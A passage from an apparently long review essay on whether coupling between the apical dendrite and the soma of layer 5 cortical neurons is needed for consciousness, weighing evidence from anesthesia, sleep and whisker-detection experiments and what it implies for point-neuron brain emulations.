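Dror and colleagues make a similar objection directly to Milinkovic and Aru, who appeal to the unity, variety, coherence over time and context sensitivity of conscious experience without establishing that these features need hybrid or energy-limited computation. Milinkovic partly answers this in his talk. He argues that a subject has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, and that continuous signals may help it do so. Electric fish, for example, send out discrete pulses and sense changes in the continuous field around them, which helps them tell themselves apart from their environment.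 This shows that a continuous field can help draw that boundary, but not that the processing behind it must be continuous. A robot with electrodes and a digital processor might draw the same boundary.

Someone could instead claim that biology matters to consciousness even if a machine could do all the same information processing. Klatzmann and Doerig admit that this could be true but call it untestable, because the machine would pass every behavioural test that the brain passes. The claim that the machine does have experience is just as hard to test. Their argument therefore shifts the burden of proof without showing that a digital emulation would be conscious.

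### Structure that belongs to the simulation itself

A common objection to digital minds is that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that a simulation can have some of the brain's causal structure in its own right. Their test is whether the states that observers label are also states that make a difference inside the machine. They illustrate it with a system of two binary variables, $x$ and $y$, that receives an input $u$ at each step:

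$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", and the system's output is $x$. If the system starts with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$ and the input stays at 0, the output alternates between 0 and 1. If someone forces $y$ to 0 at the start, the output stays at 0. A computer that stores $x$ and $y$ in two registers behaves the same way when someone changes the register holding $y$. A lookup table could list the right output for every series of inputs, but it need not contain anything that corresponds to $y$. Kanai and Ma say the computer with registers has the system's structure, while the table merely imitates its output.

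The same test applies to a simulated dendrite. A digital two-compartment model stores the apical voltage $V_d$ and uses it at every step to calculate the somatic voltage $V_s$. Changing the stored value changes what the soma does next, so $V_d$ is more than an observer's label. A single point neuron has no separate apical state to change.

From here Kanai and Ma derive a conditional result. If consciousness depends only on causal and computational structure of this kind, any system with the same structure has the same conscious properties, whether or not people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. For copies that are only approximate, they add the assumption that

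$$d_Q \le L\,d_K$$

where $d_K$ measures how much two systems differ in structure, $d_Q$ measures how much they differ in conscious properties, and $L$ is a constant. Small errors in the copy would then make only small differences to experience.

Milinkovic and Aru would dispute the condition, and Kanai and Ma's mathematics does not resolve the dispute. Their construction covers only deterministic systems with finitely many states that change in discrete steps, which leaves out the continuity in question. Kanai and Ma accept that if precise continuous dynamics matter, the comparison has to include them. They also insist that a critic must say which structure the simulation lacks. Milinkovic and Aru have done that, but evidence that experience depends on that structure is still missing.

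### Integrated information theory and the hardware

Integrated information theory (IIT) also implies that an emulation on a conventional computer would have no experience. Under the theory, experience depends on the physical causes and effects in the hardware, which stay much the same whatever neuron model the machine runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and Christof Koch draw this conclusion even for a simulation that copies every neuron and synapse.

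Integrated information, measured in ibits, is how far a system's causal power exceeds that of its separate parts. Chandaria and colleagues describe a 2024 example from Findlay and others in which a network of four binary units scored 391.25 ibits, while a 117-unit computer that always produced the same output as the network scored less than 6. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer running a brain simulation would probably break up into many small causal parts, while a silicon brain wired much like a natural one would count as conscious.

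Kanai and Ma object that IIT's conclusion about whether a computer is conscious depends on the choice of units. IIT analyses usually take the computer's physical components as units, but combinations of components might better reflect how the system organizes itself. Under IIT, a system can also be conscious at only one grain, the one with the most integrated causal power. Without that rule, a simulation might have experience at the grain of its simulated neurons, whatever was true of the transistors.

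If IIT is right, how much experience an emulation has depends more on its hardware than on whether it uses point neurons or detailed dendrites. A network of point neurons built as physical circuits, with dense connections running in both directions, could have some experience, while a perfect simulation of every dendrite on a conventional computer would have almost none.

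## Whether consciousness fades when the dendrite is decoupled: anesthesia and sleep

The argument against point neurons starts from the premise that a brain is conscious only while its layer 5 pyramidal cells are coupled. Anesthesia and sleep let researchers test this premise, because they can record from an animal's neurons as it loses and regains consciousness within hours. If the premise is true, coupling should disappear whenever consciousness does and return with it.

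Nearly all the recordings come from mice and rats, which cannot describe what they experience, so experimenters infer unconsciousness from stillness and lack of response. That inference is reasonable for a deeply anesthetized mouse but much less reliable for a dreaming one.

### Light on the apical tuft

Suzuki and Larkum published the central experiment in 2020. They used mice whose neurons had a light-activated channel, so a flash of light raised the voltage of the membrane it hit. The two researchers developed a tiny optical probe that could light up just the far end of the apical dendrites, according to Suzuki and Aru. The flash stood in for feedback from higher cortical areas and the thalamus. They recorded the voltage outside the cells along the length of the dendrites to track how far the activity travelled towards the cell bodies.

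The flash quickly made the cells fire in awake mice, but in anesthetized mice the activity died away along the dendrite and produced few or no output spikes. The result was the same with isoflurane (an inhaled gas), urethane, and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine.

The flash makes this experiment stronger than a recording alone. An anesthetized brain probably sends less feedback to layer 1, so a quiet dendrite might only mean that no input was arriving. Suzuki and Larkum supplied the input themselves, and the signal still failed to reach the soma, so it must have been lost because of something in the cell or its immediate surroundings. The cause may not have been the dendritic membrane, since neighbouring inhibitory neurons can also stop an apical signal, as Larkum and colleagues had shown in slices in 1999.

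Suzuki and Aru argue against the possibility that the cell bodies had simply become harder to excite, because signals arriving near the soma still make these cells fire under anesthesia. *Translaminar recurrence from layer 5 suppresses superficial cortical layers* supports their argument for urethane. When experimenters drove layer 5 cells directly with light, firing rose about as much under urethane as it did when the same mice were awake.

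The drugs' shared effect matters because they act on different molecules. Isoflurane strengthens inhibition, among other effects, while ketamine blocks NMDA receptors. Phillips and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that apical function could be a common pathway for such different drugs, and Suzuki and Larkum's result fits that proposal. But the drugs might weaken apical signals through different mechanisms. Ketamine could do so just by preventing NMDA spikes in the tuft, without affecting the gate further down the trunk. Anesthetics also share other effects on the cortex, any of which might be what removes consciousness.

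### Blocking the receptors and the thalamus

Suzuki and Larkum also decoupled the cells without an anesthetic, by blocking the receptors that are responsible for coupling according to DIT or by silencing the higher-order thalamus. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, a paper on another inhaled anesthetic, reports that they silenced the thalamus by applying muscimol, a drug that silences neurons by activating inhibitory receptors, to its posteromedial nucleus.

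These interventions are good evidence about what coupling requires but much weaker evidence about consciousness, because Suzuki and Larkum measured whether apical activity reached the soma. DIT does not predict that an animal will lose consciousness when one patch of its cortex is decoupled, so a mouse that stayed awake would not refute it. The experiment would confirm the theory only if the decoupling covered much of the cortex and the mouse lost consciousness as a result.

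The thalamic result also allows two explanations of anesthesia. An anesthetic might act on the dendrite directly, or it might quiet the thalamus, which would then stop supplying the glutamate that keeps the dendrite's passage open. In the second case, decoupling would still occur, but as a later effect. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes anesthetics acting directly on sensory parts of the thalamus. In mice, propofol made the cells that relay touch signals worse at adding up their inputs and less likely to fire. In rats, high concentrations of isoflurane turned the thalamus's sustained response to a whisker movement into a brief one.

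Those findings also qualify the common claim that anesthesia disrupts feedback but does not affect feedforward signals. The first part of a sensory response may reach the cortex while the rest is lost.

### Synchrony across layer 5

In *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) recorded spontaneous activity in mice. Under several anesthetics, layer 5 pyramidal cells began to fire together, even when they were far apart. No other type of cortical cell did so consistently. The synchrony had no regular rhythm. It was absent from the cortical cells that send input to layer 5, so the layer 5 cells had not simply inherited it from them.

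Activity was synchronous in both the apical and the basal dendrites, but only the basal activity still matched the timing of activity in the soma. One would expect this if the apical dendrites had stopped influencing the cell's output. The finding supports Suzuki and Larkum's result in a brain that was not artificially stimulated.

The synchrony between cells appeared as the mice lost consciousness and disappeared as they recovered. Suzuki and Aru say the mismatch between dendrite and soma changed at the same moments. In summarizing their own results, however, Bharioke and colleagues report this timing only for the synchrony, which they suggest may contribute to unconsciousness.

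Synchrony could do harm without any help from dendrites, because cells that fire together carry less information than cells that fire independently. Suppose $N$ equally noisy cells signal the same quantity, and the noise in any two of them has correlation $\rho$. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

$$N_{eff} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent cells. With 1,000 cells and a correlation of 0.01, this comes to about 91. At a correlation of 0.1 it falls to about 10. The correlations are only illustrative, but they show how a modest rise in synchrony could strip the cortex's main output cells of most of what they would otherwise convey.

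A network of point neurons can also become synchronous. If synchrony itself abolishes experience under anesthesia, the finding gives no reason to think that experience depends on apical dendrites, although decoupling might still cause the synchrony in real layer 5 cells.

### Smaller signals in the dendrite

A third measurement comes from a study of learning, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers watched layer 5 cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, using a protein that glows when calcium rises. They recorded each cell both low on the apical trunk, as a stand-in for the soma, and higher up, just below the fork.

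In awake mice the two signals nearly always rose together, but their relative sizes varied. Francioni and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the size of a dendritic event from the size $S$ of the somatic event that accompanies it. The residual is whatever the line fails to predict in the dendritic event $D$:

$$r = D - (a + bS)$$

A positive residual means the dendrite was more active than expected from the soma's activity. In wakefulness the residuals average zero because the line was fitted to waking events. Under isoflurane, the mean across 160 neurons fell to −0.52 (arbitrary units), so the dendrites lost more activity than the drop in somatic activity could explain.

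This is independent evidence that anesthesia affects the apical dendrite in particular, but it isn't evidence of decoupling in Suzuki and Larkum's sense. Francioni and colleagues interpret the effect as a loss of feedback input. A tuft that receives less input would produce smaller signals even if those signals could still pass freely to the soma.

Their data also conflict with those from Basel. A University of Basel news release on Bharioke and colleagues' work, *When unconscious, the brain is anything but "silent"*, reports that layer 5 pyramidal cells were the only cortical cells to become more active under anesthesia. In the retrosplenial cortex, by contrast, isoflurane cut the rate of somatic events in these cells to about a tenth of its waking level. Differences in area, dose or method may explain the conflict. Until it is resolved, it isn't safe to make simple claims about how active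 layer 5 is under anesthesia.

Another experiment in the same study is a problem for DIT. Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory cells in layer 1 that act on apical dendrites. The mean residual dropped to −0.87 across 1,886 neurons, a larger fall than under isoflurane. Mice under this stimulation were awake and attempted a task, though they failed to learn it. The two figures come from different strains of mice and may not be strictly comparable. The stimulation also affected only one region, and DIT allows a conscious animal to have some decoupled cortex. Even so, a local loss of dendritic signal as large as the one under anesthesia is not enough for unconsciousness.

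### Weaker feedback synapses

Anesthetics may also interfere with feedback before it enters the dendrite. *Selective effects of isoflurane on cortico-cortical feedback afferent responses* (Murphy, Krause and Banks, 2019) tested this in slices of mouse brain. The researchers put light-activated channels into the fibres of one of four pathways at a time, so that a flash released transmitter only from those fibres. Two pathways ran from the thalamus to layers 1 and 4 of an association area. The other two were a feedforward pathway from a visual area to the anterior cingulate cortex, which is higher in the hierarchy, and a feedback pathway in the opposite direction.

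A column of electrodes measured where current flowed into the cells. In the simplest version of the method, the voltages $\phi$ at three neighbouring contacts, a distance $h$ apart, give the current at depth $z$:

$$\text{CSD}(z) \approx -\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z+h) - 2\phi(z) + \phi(z-h)}{h^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the conductivity of the tissue. The result is negative where the voltage dips below that of its neighbours, which marks a place where current is entering cells. A smaller dip after the same flash means a weaker synaptic response.

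Isoflurane weakened the feedback responses far more than the other three. *Synaptic and network responses to afferent inputs in higher order cortex*, a doctoral thesis by Murphy (2020) that includes the study, reports a loss of 14.9 percent for every 0.1 millimolar of the drug. The loss would be about 45 percent at 0.3 millimolar and about 79 percent at 0.53 millimolar, the highest concentration used. An earlier study by Raz and colleagues, *Preferential effect of isoflurane on top-down vs. bottom-up pathways in sensory cortex*, found a similar effect in the auditory cortex, where isoflurane weakened responses to sights, which arrive largely through feedback, more than responses to sounds. In slices, the loss was 13.5 percent per 0.1 millimolar.

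The thalamic fibres in layer 1 were largely spared, which surprised Murphy and colleagues. These fibres end in the same layer as the cortical feedback, and DIT gives them a central role. In recordings without an anesthetic, Murphy and colleagues also found that the thalamic fibres had a stronger effect than cortical feedback. They could raise the voltage of a layer 5 cell by an estimated 21 millivolts, compared with 5.7 for cortical feedback, and made the cells fire on 36 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent.

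So under isoflurane, the stronger input to layer 1, from the thalamus, still works at the synapse. This is consistent with Suzuki and Larkum's finding of a block further down the dendrite. In a living brain, though, the thalamus may send little through those synapses. Slice experiments cannot test this because the thalamic fibres in a slice fire only when the experimenter stimulates them. Murphy and colleagues think the loss of feedback alone is unlikely to be responsible for unconsciousness.

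The distinction matters for emulation because a modeller using point neurons could lower the weights on cortical feedback to reproduce the effect that Murphy and colleagues found. The table sorts the anesthesia results by this distinction.

| Experiment | Change under anesthesia | Can a point-neuron network show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Larkum | activity in the tuft no longer makes the cell fire | only by turning down every apical synapse |
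| Bharioke and colleagues | layer 5 cells fire together; apical activity no longer keeps time with the soma | the first change yes, the second no |
| Francioni and colleagues | dendritic signals shrink relative to somatic ones | no |
| Murphy and colleagues | cortical feedback synapses weaken | yes |

### Anesthetic effects outside the dendrite

*Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* identifies a different kind of target, the potassium channel Kv1.2, whose current holds a cell back from firing. In pyramidal cells, such channels are concentrated near the start of the axon, where output spikes begin. An anesthetic that acts there would make the cell less responsive to all its inputs, both apical and basal. This effect could still look like decoupling in an experiment that stimulated only the tuft, because apical signals weaken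 on their way to the soma and would be the first to fall below threshold.

This mechanism is compatible with the findings of Suzuki and Larkum, who used other drugs and saw activity fade along the dendrite itself. But it shows that an anesthetic can suppress layer 5 cells without a special effect on the apical trunk. If sevoflurane still lets signals pass along the trunk in unconscious animals, decoupling cannot be the common cause of anesthesia.

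Pardo-Valencia and colleagues reported in 2024 that layer 5 can show wake-like activity without any lightening of the anesthesia. This challenges the view that consciousness is a waking pattern of layer 5 firing. DIT makes a narrower claim, which could still be true if basal input alone drove the wake-like firing, or if the wake-like region was too small to matter. Deciding between these possibilities would require repeating Suzuki and Larkum's flash experiment in the wake-like tissue.

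### Dendrites during sleep spindles

If decoupling causes unconsciousness in general, it should also occur in deep sleep. Suzuki and Aru argue that it probably does, and call it the common cellular mechanism of unconsciousness in anesthesia and deep sleep, two quite different states. They rely on a study of sleep spindles, which are bursts of brain waves in non-REM sleep that last from half a second to three seconds.

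In *Cortical dendritic activity correlates with spindle-rich oscillations during sleep in rodents*, Seibt, Richard and colleagues (2017) used an optical fibre on the surface of the cortex to record calcium signals from hundreds of layer 5 dendrites at once in freely moving rats. The signals were largest in a short stage at the end of non-REM episodes, when spindles are common. They rose and fell with the power of brain waves between 9 and 16 cycles per second, the frequency range of spindles. Recordings from nearby neurons in layers 2 and 3 showed no such relation.

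The results for single cells are less consistent. Seibt and colleagues imaged 142 dendrites and 89 cell bodies in mice, and calcium rose with spindle power in 75 percent of the dendrites and 78 percent of the cell bodies. The relation was weaker in the cell bodies, and it disappeared there in mice in which only layer 5 pyramidal cells carried the calcium indicator. The team suspects that inhibitory neurons had contaminated the first set of cell bodies. They also recorded output spikes from 23 layer 5 cells in two rats. Firing did not change significantly during spindles and instead followed slower waves.

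Suzuki and Aru's summary that dendrites followed the spindles while layer 5 cell bodies did not therefore agrees with the spike recordings and the cleaner of the two calcium data sets. Their claim that layer 2/3 pyramidal cells showed no such mismatch has less support. Seibt and colleagues never compared the dendrites of layer 2/3 cells with their cell bodies, so their data cannot show whether the two matched.

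Seibt and colleagues recorded dendrites, cell bodies and spikes separately, so they did not follow activity from a dendrite to its own soma. Active dendrites alongside unchanged firing suggest decoupling, but the study did not test for it with a flash of light to the dendrites, as Suzuki and Larkum did. Seibt and colleagues favor the explanation that inhibition near the soma suppresses firing during spindles. This differs from DIT, in which the passage closes in the dendrite itself. Strong inhibition of the soma would also reduce its response to basal input.

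Seibt and colleagues, who were interested in memory, suggest that active dendrites in a sleeping brain may be changing their synapses. Apical activity could then have a function even when it has no effect on the cell's output. This fits the theorists' description of apical isolation, which allows for such changes.

### REM sleep and dreaming

REM sleep is a harder test because sleepers lie still and ignore their surroundings, yet often report vivid dreams when woken. DIT should therefore predict that cells are coupled in REM sleep. Phillips and colleagues predict apical drive, in which the tuft makes the cell fire with little sensory input.

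Aime and colleagues found something close to the opposite in *Paradoxical somatodendritic decoupling supports cortical plasticity during REM sleep* (2022). In the prefrontal cortex of sleeping mice, one class of inhibitory cell suppressed the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons, while another lifted inhibition from the dendrites. In the University of Bern's *How sleep helps to process emotions*, senior researcher Antoine Adamantidis describes the result as "soma wide asleep and dendrites wide awake" and says that the inhibition completely blocks the circuit's output.

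Both halves of this arrangement affected learning. When Aime and colleagues suppressed dendritic activity during REM sleep, mice that had been learning to tell a danger signal from a safety signal lost the distinction. When they instead released the cell bodies from inhibition, the mice distinguished the signals better. Dendritic activity during REM sleep may therefore support memory and have little to do with dreams. *REM sleep promotes experience-dependent dendritic spine elimination in the mouse cortex* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2020) also links REM sleep to a lasting change in dendrites, the removal of spines after new experience.

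The source of the decoupling is also awkward for DIT, which expects the thalamus to couple dendrite and soma. Aime and colleagues traced the decoupling mostly to neurons in the central medial thalamus, so this thalamic nucleus appears to decouple them instead.

A defender of apical drive could reply that dreaming might depend on coupled cells in sensory areas rather than in the prefrontal cortex. Dreams are full of sights, and their weak logic and poor self-control have often led researchers to suspect that prefrontal areas contribute less than usual. But Borsa, Aime and Adamantidis (2024), in *Somato-dendritic decoupling in the retrosplenial cortex neurons during REM sleep*, also report decoupling further back in the cortex. A group at Humboldt University, where Suzuki and Larkum did their experiment, has since looked at a primary sensory area.

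*Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states* (Seignette et al., 2026), a conference abstract, reports that in the touch area of the mouse cortex, apical calcium activity fell during REM sleep while the cell bodies fired as much as before or more. The group suspects that the dendrites were suppressed by the same kind of layer 1 inhibitory cell that Francioni and colleagues activated with light. This pattern is the reverse of the one in the prefrontal cortex, where the dendrites were active and the cell bodies were suppressed.

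Neither pattern is apical drive. Seignette's is more damaging to apical dendrite theories if mice dream as people do, because layer 5 cells would then be firing freely in a dreaming brain while their apical dendrites are quiet. The finding also conflicts with the results of Seibt and colleagues, who imaged dendrites in the touch area and found more calcium activity in REM sleep than in wakefulness. They imaged the apical shaft, where the signal could include output spikes travelling back up from the soma. That might explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it does.

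The theories could still be compatible with both REM studies, because the studies compare activity at the two ends of the cell, which can differ even when the ends are coupled. A quiet tuft might still pass on the few signals it generates. Suzuki and Larkum's method would test this directly by stimulating the tuft with light during REM sleep and counting the output spikes. If DIT is right and mice dream, the light should make the cells fire almost as much as it does in waking mice.

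### Unconscious or only disconnected

An unresponsive animal may have no experience, or it may have experiences unrelated to its surroundings. Researchers call the second condition disconnected consciousness, and dreaming is an everyday example. The animal's behaviour does not show which condition it is in. Human reports help, but many anesthetics also impair memory, so a patient who remembers nothing may have experienced something and forgotten it.

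People who have received enough ketamine to stop responding often describe vivid, dreamlike experiences afterwards. Yet ketamine was part of one of the three treatments that decoupled layer 5 cells in Suzuki and Larkum's mice. If a dose that leaves people dreaming also decouples their layer 5 cells, consciousness does not require coupling.

However, the mice received ketamine together with xylazine, a sedative that reduces the release of noradrenaline. According to Marvan and colleagues, noradrenaline makes apical calcium spikes easier to trigger, so xylazine could have caused some or all of the decoupling. The mixture may also have put the mice into a deeper state than the one in which people have ketamine dreams. Repeating the flash under ketamine alone, over a range of doses, would test both possibilities. DIT predicts that coupling would survive at doses comparable to those that leave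 people dreaming.

| State | Responds to surroundings? | Do people report experience? | Findings in rodents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | yes | yes | coupled |
| Isoflurane | no | usually not | decoupled |
| Ketamine | no | often | decoupled, with xylazine added |
| Non-REM sleep with spindles | little | sometimes | dendrites active, firing unchanged |
| REM sleep | little | usually | dendrite and soma out of step |

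In the table, the rodent findings track responsiveness more closely than experience. Some separation of dendrite from soma occurs in every state in which an animal does not respond to its surroundings, including the two in which people most often report experiences. This suggests that coupling may have to do with connection to the surroundings, perhaps because a brain needs context to use sensory input. An emulation without coupling might then be something like a permanent dreamer, with experiences that its surroundings do little to shape.

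The evidence is too mixed to support that conclusion firmly. The ketamine result comes from a mixture of drugs, and the sleep results are based on differences in activity, which are weaker evidence of decoupling than a flash whose effect fails to reach the soma. The table does rule out a confident claim that decoupling and the absence of experience have been found to go together. Only the isoflurane and urethane results fit that claim without special exceptions, and under both drugs the animal also stops responding.

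### Correlation, blockade and reversal

Most of these findings are correlations. An anesthetic removes consciousness at the same time as it removes coupling, strong feedback synapses and independent firing in layer 5. Timing can help a little, because if coupling returned several minutes after an animal woke, it could not be necessary for being awake. But if several changes start and end together, any of them could still explain the loss of consciousness.

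Blockade provides stronger evidence because the experimenter removes one thing and observes the effect. Suzuki and Larkum used receptor blockers to show that coupling depends on those receptors. To establish that consciousness depends on coupling, someone would have to decouple layer 5 cells across most of an awake animal's cortex, leave their response to basal input intact and see whether the animal became unconscious. Drugs that block acetylcholine or glutamate receptors throughout the brain would not be specific enough, because they also affect many other cells.

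Several experiments have come close to reversing anesthesia, which means restoring consciousness while the anesthetic is still present. Suzuki and Aru review studies in which electrical stimulation of the central thalamus partly roused anesthetized macaques and improved the condition of minimally conscious patients. The monkeys' level of consciousness rose and fell with activity in the central thalamus and in deep cortical cells, including those of layer 5. In another experiment, a drug that activates acetylcholine receptors in the prefrontal cortex sped up recovery from anesthesia. Murphy and colleagues cite work in which activating thalamic cells that project widely to layer 1 quickly woke sleeping mice and shifted the brain waves of anesthetized mice towards a waking pattern.

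Each of these treatments might work by restoring the coupling from dendrite to soma. Suzuki and Aru find the idea tempting but present it as speculation. Thalamic stimulation excites many kinds of cortical cell, and acetylcholine makes neurons more excitable in several ways, so either could rouse an animal even if coupling didn't matter. Thalamic stimulation also restored consciousness only in part, which Suzuki and Aru take to mean that the thalamus is not sufficient and that something in the cortex must recover too. The partial recovery could equally mean that an electrode reaches only part of the thalamus.

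The missing test is to restore coupling alone under anesthesia. Experimenters could give layer 5 cells an artificial receptor that triggers the same internal reactions as the metabotropic receptors but responds only to a drug with no other effect. They would keep the isoflurane constant, give the drug, and flash light on the tuft to confirm that apical signals were reaching the soma again. They would also have to check that the cells had not simply become easier to excite through their basal dendrites, and then look for signs of waking.

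If the animal woke, that would be the best evidence yet that anesthetics abolish consciousness by decoupling these cells. If it did not, the failure would not count heavily against DIT unless the researchers had also supplied apical input. Isoflurane also weakens the synapses that carry cortical feedback, so even a recoupled dendrite might have little to transmit.

An awakening would not settle whether coupling is itself part of a conscious state or only switches on large-scale brain activity. To find out, researchers would have to restart that activity while keeping the dendrites decoupled, for instance by driving the cell bodies directly in the patterns they produce when the animal is awake. If a mouse woke, that would show that waking behaviour, though not necessarily consciousness, is possible without coupling.

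## Whether apical dendrites drive perception in awake brains

Anesthetics and sleep change many things in the brain at once. In an awake animal, researchers can instead excite or suppress the apical dendrites in one small area and test whether the animal notices more or less. If DIT and AA are right, apical activity should differ between the touches and sights an animal perceives and those it misses.

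### Faint touches on a whisker

In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016), Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues trained mice to lick when a whisker moved. Some movements were easy to notice, but near the detection threshold the mice licked in response to the same movement on some trials and not others.

Meanwhile, the team measured calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in the touch area of the cortex. According to Aru and colleagues, as the movement got stronger, the dendritic signal and the mice's rate of licking rose along much the same curve. Near the threshold, the signal also predicted whether a mouse would respond.

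In this task, the mouse can lick after a touch (a hit) or fail to (a miss). Without a touch, it can lick (a false alarm) or hold still (a correct rejection). *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, which fits a network model to the task, reports that bursts caused by dendritic calcium spikes distinguished hits and false alarms from misses and correct rejections. The bursts were therefore associated with licking, whether or not anything had touched the whisker.

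Takahashi and colleagues then changed the dendritic activity with drugs and light. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* reports that the mice detected fewer touches when the team suppressed the dendrites and more when it excited them. This goes beyond correlation and shows that something about the dendrites' activity affects what the mice do.

Layer 5 contains two classes of pyramidal cell. One sends axons out of the cortex and has a thick apical dendrite with a wide tuft, and the other projects only within the forebrain and has a thinner dendrite. In *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020) used mouse lines to study each class separately. Dendritic activation in the first class almost exclusively determined whether the mice detected a touch. *Burst control*, a study of how layer 5 cells produce bursts, reports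 that blocking these cells' output to targets below the cortex suppressed detection.

Those targets include the higher-order thalamus, as DIT requires. For the whiskers, this is the posteromedial nucleus (POm). *Posteromedial thalamic nucleus activity significantly contributes to perceptual discrimination* reports that suppressing POm in animals using their whiskers to tell stimuli apart impaired their performance, and more so as the task got harder. POm contributed only if it received input from the primary touch area.

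This supports the loop between cortex and thalamus that DIT describes, but POm projects to many kinds of cortical cell, so silencing it removes far more than the input to layer 5 tufts. The layer 5 cells also project to the superior colliculus, which helps an animal orient, and to the striatum, which helps it select actions. Blocking those routes could stop a mouse from licking even if it felt the touch.

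### What a lick can show

When Takahashi and colleagues excited the dendrites with light, the mice also licked more often when nothing had touched the whisker. Aru and colleagues suggest, as "a bold but highly plausible interpretation", that the mice felt an illusory touch. The mice might instead have become more inclined to lick.

Signal detection theory shows why licks alone cannot decide between these explanations. Suppose that on each trial the mouse has some amount of internal evidence for a touch. The evidence varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0 without a touch and $s$ with one. The mouse licks if the evidence exceeds a criterion $k$. The rates of hits and false alarms are then:

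$$H = \Phi(s - k), \qquad F = \Phi(-k)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If exciting the dendrites adds an amount $\delta$ to the evidence on every trial, the rates become $\Phi(s + \delta - k)$ and $\Phi(\delta - k)$. If it leaves the evidence alone and lowers the criterion by $\delta$, the formulas come out exactly the same. The table shows these and two other possibilities, with illustrative values of $s = 1.5$ and $k = 1$.

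| Effect of exciting the dendrites | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 16% |
| Adds 0.5 to the evidence on every trial | 84% | 31% |
| Lowers the criterion by 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| Raises only the response to a touch, from 1.5 to 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Multiplies the response and the background noise by 1.5 | 80% | 25% |

The fourth row is closest to pure apical amplification (AA), and it predicts no extra false alarms. To explain the extra false alarms, a defender of AA has to say that the light either amplified background activity, as in the last row, or produced apical drive.

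A better task would train mice to lick left when one whisker is touched and right when another is, which could distinguish a phantom touch from a general readiness to lick. If exciting the dendrites that serve the first whisker produced extra licks only to the left, general readiness could not explain them. The mouse might still have felt nothing, since unconscious processing can also steer a choice. Only people can describe what they felt, and nobody has done this experiment on a person's apical dendrites.

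The timing of the feedback raises a separate doubt. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* points out that in recordings by Manita and colleagues, the feedback arrived too long after the first response to touch for the coincidence mechanism to work. Marvan and colleagues allow for a slower process, noting that a conscious percept takes about 200 milliseconds to form, which leaves time for several rounds of amplification, each adding detail. This process could accommodate late feedback if the cells are still firing when it arrives.

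### Dendrite and soma in awake mice

Slice experiments suggested that the tuft would often be active by itself, because it is electrically remote from the soma. Two groups tested this in the primary visual cortex of awake mice by imaging calcium in the tuft and soma of the same layer 5 cells.

In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019) recorded from 156 cells in five mice. They compared the signal at each soma with the signal at a point on its apical trunk about 360 micrometres higher up. The average correlation was 0.54. Even two branches of the same dendrite reached only 0.75, so measurement noise probably accounts for some of the gap between 0.54 and a perfect correlation.

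Most calcium events at one end coincided with an event at the other. To allow for the size of the events, the team calculated a coupling index:

$$\text{coupling index} = \frac{\int \text{paired events}}{\int \text{all events}}$$

The integrals add up the calcium signal over time. In a typical cell, about 82 percent of dendritic events were paired with an event in the soma, and paired events were between five and six times as large as unpaired ones. The index is therefore higher, at about 97 percent. Showing the mice films increased activity in both the soma and the dendrites but did not change the correlation between them. Running had the same effects.

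In slices, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that slow trains of output spikes travelling up the trunk produced almost no dendritic calcium signal, while trains at 200 spikes per second triggered dendritic spikes and a large signal. They conclude that the signals in awake mice reflect dendritic spikes. If so, such spikes are a routine part of cortical activity rather than a rare response to coincidences.

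In *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019) used a more sensitive indicator and extended the measurements into the tuft. Activity in branches of the same tuft had a correlation of 0.92. Only about 3 percent of events appeared in one imaged branch but not another, and most of those were barely large enough to detect. Almost every event in the tuft also appeared in the soma, but about 40 percent of somatic events faded before they reached the far end of the tuft.

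These results partly support DIT, because in awake mice the tuft and soma are active together nearly all the time. But the images cannot show that the tuft was influencing the soma. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues took an image about every 65 milliseconds, which is much too slow to tell whether an event began in the dendrite or the soma. The asymmetry that Francioni and colleagues found suggests that many of the signals travel up from the soma to the tuft.

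A cell whose ends are always active together may still need more than the single voltage of a point neuron. The two-compartment neuron of Pastorelli and colleagues produced a burst that a point neuron given the same input did not, and calcium would rise at both ends at once during that burst. Correlated activity is therefore consistent with the dendrite and soma producing bursts together, but it does count against models in which the tuft regularly carries a separate signal that does not affect the soma.

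Faster recordings are beginning to show which way spikes travel between the dendrite and the soma. *Dynamics of somato-dendritic activity in cortical pyramidal neurons during visual processing*, a 2026 conference abstract from University College London, reports electrical recordings from the dendrite and soma of single cells in awake mice. Some spikes started in the dendrite and travelled down to the soma, while output spikes travelled up into the dendrite. All the visual stimuli made the downward spikes more likely, especially stimuli that matched the soma's preferences. Stimuli around the cell's receptive field, the part of the scene to which it normally responds, did most to help output spikes travel up. Dendritic spikes therefore do reach the soma in awake mice, but the results don't fit a simple division in which sensory signals go up and context comes down.

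### Bursts that come too early

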